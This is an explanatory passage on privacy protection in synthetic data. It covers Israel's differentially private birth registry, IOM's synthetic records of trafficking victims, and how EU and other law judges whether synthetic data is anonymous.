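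Privacy loss adds up across releases. If a hospital publishes a new dataset every year with an epsilon of 1, a patient who appears in ten of them has a total epsilon of 10. Gaussian noise and careful accounting can make the total somewhat smaller, but it still grows with every release. The hospital can set a lifetime limit and stop publishing when it reaches that limit. But it can't limit what the patient's insurer and pharmacy publish from their own records, and nobody tracks the total across all three.

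The guarantee also doesn't cover people whose data the publisher treated as public. Several of the best private image methods start from a model trained on pictures from the web, and some use Stable Diffusion, which has reproduced photographs of identifiable people. A hospital that adds noise when adapting such a model protects its own patients' data, but not the people in the web pictures, who may never have agreed to this use. It also doesn't protect a patient whose scan is already in the "public" collection.

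### Israel's birth registry

Israel's release of birth data illustrates the decisions a careful publisher has to make. In February 2024, the Ministry of Health published data on 165,915 births in 2014. Each row gives the month, the mother's age group, how many live births she has had, the week of pregnancy, and the baby's sex and weight.

The ministry wanted a table of individual births and rejected Hod and Canetti's first proposal, a fixed set of noisy statistics. Officials also distrusted synthetic data because they feared the public would regard it as fake. Hod and Canetti won them over with a test called faithfulness. It pairs each published row with a different real birth, and a pair counts as a match if the month, sex and number of previous births are the same and at most one of the other columns is one step off. No more than 5% of the rows could be left unmatched. The ministry was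 therefore requiring the closeness to real records that vendors' distance tests treat as a warning.

Faithfulness was one of eight tests, and the others covered the statistics that researchers were likely to use:

| Test | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error in any table of counts, as a share of all births | 1% | 0.44% |
| Largest error in the average birth weight of a group | 100 g | 28.6 g |
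| Rows with no matching real birth | 5% | 3.9% |

The software fitted PrivBayes with an epsilon of 4 and ran the tests with an epsilon of 0.99, since the tests also use the real records. It repeated this with different settings until a version passed. Under a theorem on private selection, publishing only the first version that passes uses twice the privacy budget of one attempt, however many attempts it takes, so the total epsilon was 2 × 4.99 = 9.98. Hod and Canetti had used the American birth records to find settings with at least a 10% chance of passing, so that the search would end.

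An error of 0.44% is about 730 births, which is negligible in a count of all boys but could exceed a count of a few hundred premature babies. The data group together all babies under 1,500 grams, and all births before week 29. The ministry left out more recent years, dozens of other fields, and twins and other multiple births, which made up about 4.6% of births. Excluding multiple births simplified the unit of protection, because each row was one birth and one baby. But a mother who gave birth twice in 2014 has two rows, so the limit on her privacy loss is about 20.

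Hod and Canetti avoided several of the bugs described above. They changed PrivBayes to take each column's range from a list fixed in advance, and replaced its random number generator with a secure one. They lacked the resources for a full audit, and kept the fitted model private partly because their packages had known weaknesses in how they rounded numbers. After the release, they found that they had calculated the noise for one test using half the correct sensitivity, so they doubled the epsilon they reported for that test. They also found a way to use 0.43 less epsilon, but running the process again would have used more privacy budget than they and the ministry would accept.

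Before fitting the generator, the team removed fewer than 1.5% of the records as missing, extreme or implausible, partly under rules that one author and one official had added after looking at the raw data. Epsilon does not measure the effect of this step on any one family, though that effect is probably tiny.

### Records of trafficking victims

The International Organization for Migration (IOM), a United Nations agency, and its partner charities hold case records of trafficking victims. IOM used to redact cases, which it says suppressed a substantial amount of data, so it worked with Microsoft to produce synthetic records instead. Microsoft's *Design of a Privacy-Preserving Data Platform for Collaboration Against Human Trafficking* (2020) describes a rule under which the synthetic data could not contain long combinations of attributes that were rare among the real victims. Such a rule is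 risky when the publisher updates the data, because if a combination is missing from one edition and present in the next, a reader can infer that new victims with those attributes were added in between.

IOM's second dataset, on the relations between victims and perpetrators, was its first with differential privacy. Microsoft said this gave additional protection across multiple releases. Differential privacy lets a publisher calculate and limit the accumulated privacy loss, but each new edition still adds to it. IOM updated the main dataset in 2024 to cover more than 206,000 victims identified between 2002 and 2022, so a woman identified early in that period may have contributed to several editions. According to beSpacific's *Human trafficking*, each synthetic row includes gender, age group, citizenship, country of exploitation, and the traffickers' means of control. The rows do not correspond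 to actual people, so a researcher can study patterns but cannot follow an individual case.

IOM calls differential privacy "the gold standard in privacy protection", but the phrase doesn't distinguish an epsilon of 0.1 from one of 50, which guarantees far less privacy. IOM also says the data accurately preserve the statistics of the original records, a broader assurance than the numerical limits the Israeli ministry set.

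The argument that real attackers are weak is less convincing for trafficking data than for birth data. A trafficker knows his victim's age, citizenship and route, and how he controlled her, which is most of the record he needs for a membership attack. If he found that she was in the data, he would learn that she had been in contact with a charity or the authorities. He has a motive to run the attack, and she may be one of very few victims with her combination of attributes.

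Differentially private releases can also cause harm by revealing patterns about a group. If the data show that many trafficking victims with a certain citizenship entered a country by a certain route, border officials may start to treat every woman with that passport as a suspected victim or accomplice. As with the smokers' risk of lung disease, the finding does not depend on any one person's record, so a smaller epsilon would help only by making the data too noisy to show it. Ravn (2025), in *Towards synthetic data justice for development*, studies these datasets as a case of unequal power and calls for frameworks of "synthetic data justice". Whoever decides what to publish about trafficking victims has to weigh this harm separately, because it is not part of the privacy budget.

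## When the law treats synthetic data as anonymous

A publisher has a strong legal reason to call synthetic data anonymous. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers only personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. A hospital that shares personal data needs a legal basis, must tell patients how it uses their records and must keep those records secure. Patients can ask to see their data or have it deleted. None of this applies to anonymous data, which anyone may copy, sell, combine with other data and keep forever. If a hospital wrongly calls a release anonymous, its duties still apply, but nobody carries them out, and a patient whose diagnosis leaks has little chance of finding out.

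### The test in Recital 26

Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, a person is identifiable if the organisation holding the data, or anyone else, could identify them by means "reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, the time and the available technology. A purely theoretical possibility of identification does not make data personal.

In 2014 a body of EU data protection authorities, the Article 29 Working Party, named three risks that anonymisation has to deal with, which are the ones that Anonymeter scores:

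- Singling out means isolating one person's record in a dataset.
- Linkability means connecting records about the same person, for example in two different datasets.
- Inference means deducing one of a person's attributes from others with significant probability.

The draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the Working Party's successor, turn the risks into criteria called No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. Data that meet all three are anonymous, and data that fail one need further analysis. The law firm Sidley expects the final version to replace the 2014 opinion (Sidley, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026). The public consultation ran until 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026).

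The exemption covers only the synthetic data. Fitting a generator to patients' records still counts as processing personal data, so the EDPB expects publishers to have a legal basis for it and to tell people about it.

### Whose means of identification count

In EDPS v SRB, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in September 2025 on whose ability to identify people matters. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is an EU body that deals with failing banks. According to the court's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), the SRB had to decide whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español after the bank collapsed. It collected their comments, replaced the names with codes and passed some of the comments to an outside firm. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, objected that the SRB had not told people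 about the firm.

According to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data*, the court held that whether coded data are personal for the firm that receives them depends on whether that firm can reasonably identify anyone. But the SRB's duty to inform people arose when it collected their comments. The SRB knew then who had written them, so it should have named the recipient regardless of whether the firm could identify the writers.

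The same synthetic dataset can be anonymous for one organisation and personal data for another. If a hospital gives the dataset to a research institute that has no auxiliary data and no way to get any, it may be anonymous for the institute. The hospital still has the original records, so it may have to treat the dataset as personal data.

The ruling probably matters less for public downloads. The EDPB assumes that anyone can obtain public data, and its list of people who might try to identify someone includes partners, neighbours, investigative journalists, cybercriminals and foreign intelligence agencies. For records of trafficking victims, the list would have to include the traffickers. The EDPB also cites an earlier case about a press release, in which the court asked what a skilled investigative journalist could have worked out.

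In the draft, the EDPB also warns publishers not to rely on a lack of motivation to re-identify people, because motives are hard to prove and can change. It treats a contract that forbids re-identification as weaker than a law that does, and only as a supplement to technical protection.

### How much an attacker has to learn

Under the EDPB draft, an inference counts against a dataset only if it is specific and meaningful. It is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests, depends on the released data, and could not have come from general knowledge or facts about the wider population.

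To check this, a publisher can run its anonymisation process on the original data with and without the person's record. If the inference works only when the record is included, the release relates to that person. In the earlier heavy smokers example, the overall rate of lung disease would pass this check and the table by village and age would fail. The EDPB's example of a harmless inference is a bank using patterns in old loans to judge a new applicant who was never in the dataset.

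Differential privacy is based on this comparison, but the footnote doesn't mention differential privacy or set a threshold for how large a difference matters. Read literally, the footnote allows an inference only if the inference works the same way on both versions, which would require an epsilon of zero and a release that carries no information. Elsewhere the EDPB asks only that the likelihood of identification be insignificant, not zero. A publisher therefore has to justify a standard somewhere between the two.

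Under the draft, a dataset counts as anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for everyone in it, and an attack on a large dataset can succeed by exposing one person. An average attack score close to guessing is therefore not enough to show that a dataset is legally anonymous.

The attacker must also be confident enough in the result to treat the person differently. In one of the EDPB's examples, an attack correctly infers one employee's salary, but the criterion still holds because the attacker cannot tell which employee's it is. The attacker's confidence depends on what share of the candidates were in the data, which varies by attacker. For example, a jealous partner checking one name starts with better odds than someone testing every resident of a town.

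The EDPB mentions synthetic data only briefly in its discussion of inference, grouping it with AI models as data that represent correlations in the original records. An attacker could query such data to learn something new about a particular person. The EDPB also treats membership as a possible inference, and gives the example of working out that someone called Alex belongs to a rowing club. These two passages probably matter more for synthetic data than the criterion on record isolation, because an artificial row does not straightforwardly belong to anyone.

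The EDPB wants publishers to document their tests and keep the records. It also recommends reassessing the risk periodically, partly because AI agents are making attacks easier. Data that were once anonymous can become personal data again. This is a problem for public releases, because a hospital that finds a new risk when it reruns its tests cannot recall the copies.

### Turning legal risks into attacks

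The EDPB's criteria do not specify which attacks a publisher should run, but Ganev and De Cristofaro proposed a list in January 2026, six months before the draft appeared. They match singling out to differencing attacks, linkability to membership inference, and inference to attribute inference, and they treat full reconstruction as evidence of all three risks. A successful attack shows that the publisher has not addressed the corresponding risk. They set no success rate above which data stop being anonymous, because they think the threshold depends on context.

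They also argue that the assessment must cover the generator as well as one dataset drawn from it, because training is the step that uses personal data, nobody knows in advance how much the generator has memorised, and many vendors now let customers query it. They note that the EDPB, in an opinion on AI models, had already asked assessors to "consider direct access to the model". The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, by contrast, argued that synthesis makes attacks "virtually impossible" because the original observations are no longer there. The attacks on condensed images and synthetic tables have shown that this reasoning is wrong, since synthetic data can carry traces of records it does not contain.

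The mapping is harder to apply when the publisher no longer has the generator, for example if a clinic deletes it after releasing 1,000 synthetic rows.

| Legal risk | Matching attack | After the clinic deletes the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Singling out | Differencing: query the generator with and without the target's record | Impossible, but a value that only one patient has may still appear in the table |
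| Linkability | Membership inference | Possible from the table alone |
| Inference | Attribute inference | Possible from the table alone, but less accurate than with unlimited rows |

Deleting the generator helps because it limits an attacker to the released rows, and the attack by Annamalai and colleagues was much less accurate with 1,000 rows than with a million. Assessing only the generator would therefore overstate what a reader of the table can learn. The legal test considers the means people are reasonably likely to use, which cannot include a model that no longer exists.

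No outsider can run the differencing attack, but the word "Malta" in one synthetic row still reveals the only patient born there. The clinic might miss this and wrongly conclude from the first row of the table that it has dealt with singling out. Ganev and De Cristofaro acknowledge that stopping these attacks does not remove every risk of singling out, because unique combinations of values can also isolate a person.

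Membership inference also corresponds only loosely to linkability. Linking normally means connecting a record in the release to one in another dataset, such as a public register. A membership attack shows that a person's record influenced the generator, which is why the EDPB discusses it under inference. Ganev and De Cristofaro call it a proxy. A publisher should run the attack whichever heading it falls under, but should also check whether the released rows match an outside source.

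Deleting the original records also prevents the clinic from running the with-and-without comparison. In that case, the EDPB allows the clinic to show instead that an inference could have come from general knowledge or population data. That works for a pattern such as the smokers' risk of disease, but not for "Malta". It is better to test the whole procedure, check the particular table for problems, and save the results before deleting anything.

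Ganev and De Cristofaro conclude that synthetic data is not sufficiently anonymous without additional protection, which properly applied differential privacy can provide but distance tests do not. Their conclusion about distance tests is well supported, but the one about synthetic data goes further than the evidence. A generator that stores a few counts about large groups, for example, may reveal almost nothing about any individual. The evidence does show that a publisher cannot assume data is anonymous just because the rows are artificial.

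### Guidance outside the EU

The UK has its own version of the GDPR, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applies similar principles. According to Ganev and De Cristofaro, the ICO asks publishers to reduce the risk of identification to a "sufficiently remote level" and to consider the same three risks. Its main test is whether a motivated intruder with suitable skills and resources could identify people. The ICO applies this test to any technique, including synthetic data, and suggests combining synthetic data with differential privacy to protect outliers. The UK's financial regulator has warned that distance-based metrics alone do not cover every privacy concern, and it recommends considering membership attacks.

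The US health privacy rules under HIPAA, a 1996 law, give hospitals and insurers two ways to de-identify data. They can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates and small geographic areas, provided they do not actually know that the remaining information could identify someone. Or they can have a qualified expert determine that the risk of identification is very small and document the analysis. The first option requires no attack or other test, and it suits synthetic data badly. Artificial patients have no real names to remove, so a table could meet the requirement while reproducing one patient's rare combination of diagnoses. The expert option is closer to the European approach, although the rules let the expert choose the method.

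Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission published a proposed guide to generating synthetic data in 2024. It recommends five steps, including assessing the risk of re-identification after generating the data and managing any remaining risk. The guide offers advice on good practice and does not create a legal exemption.

The US standards agency NIST has published guidance (SP 800-226) on evaluating claims of differential privacy. It does not determine whether data are anonymous under any privacy law. According to Ganev and De Cristofaro, the guidance shows how many decisions such a claim depends on, including the choice of epsilon and whether the guarantee covers a row, a document or a person.

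None of this establishes a legally sufficient epsilon. Ganev and De Cristofaro report that researchers, policymakers and regulators have not agreed on one, and that many real deployments use values between 1 and 20. A regulator could reasonably treat the risk at an epsilon of 1 as insignificant. At 10, the guarantee allows an attacker to be nearly certain, so a regulator would need evidence that real attackers are much less successful than that, as Hod and Canetti argued for Israel's birth data.

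### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. Under the amendment, information would not be personal for an organisation merely because somebody else could identify the person. The Commission presented this as a way to take account of the SRB ruling, according to *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026), from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The EDPB and the EDPS objected. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, EDPS head Wojciech Wiewiórowski said that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

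The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, also took this side. The position it agreed on 21 October 2026 keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds wording on pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes. Negotiations on the final law can start only after the European Parliament agrees its own position. In early October, the camps in Parliament were still far apart, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026). Marina Kaljurand, who is drafting Parliament's position, said in July that the package should leave the definition alone, according to *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (Tar, 2026). With no final law agreed, the current definition still applies, as the court interpreted it in the SRB case.

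The D9+ business federations (2026), from 11 EU countries, told lawmakers that dropping the new definition would undermine one of the package's main aims. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticises the authorities for turning the GDPR into a "law of everything" and predicts that they will read any new exemption just as narrowly. These are interested parties or committed critics, but the burden they describe is real. If a harmless synthetic table counts as personal data, every university that wants a copy may need its own legal basis, contract and security review. This will prevent some studies of rare diseases that would have benefited patients.

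The EDPB concedes that its simplified method ignores differences between recipients and can lead a publisher to treat anonymous data as personal. Its contextual method avoids that, but the publisher has to work out who might obtain the data, what each of them knows and how that could change. In the blog post *Anonymisation After SRB*, digidata welcomes the contextual approach but argues that the framework is still too burdensome to simplify anything. A national statistics office can probably manage it, but a small charity with 400 case files probably can't. The charity may publish nothing, or buy software from a vendor that promises compliance based on a distance test.

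A looser definition would not solve the charity's problem. It would mostly help research institutes that receive data under controlled access and cannot identify anyone. A neighbour or former partner could still recognise one person's data in a public download. Critics have a stronger case when they ask for an easier way to prove that data is anonymous, such as a standard set of attacks to test against or an epsilon that regulators would accept for a given kind of data. The draft's rule on inference already allows researchers to publish patterns about populations, which are most of what they want from synthetic data.
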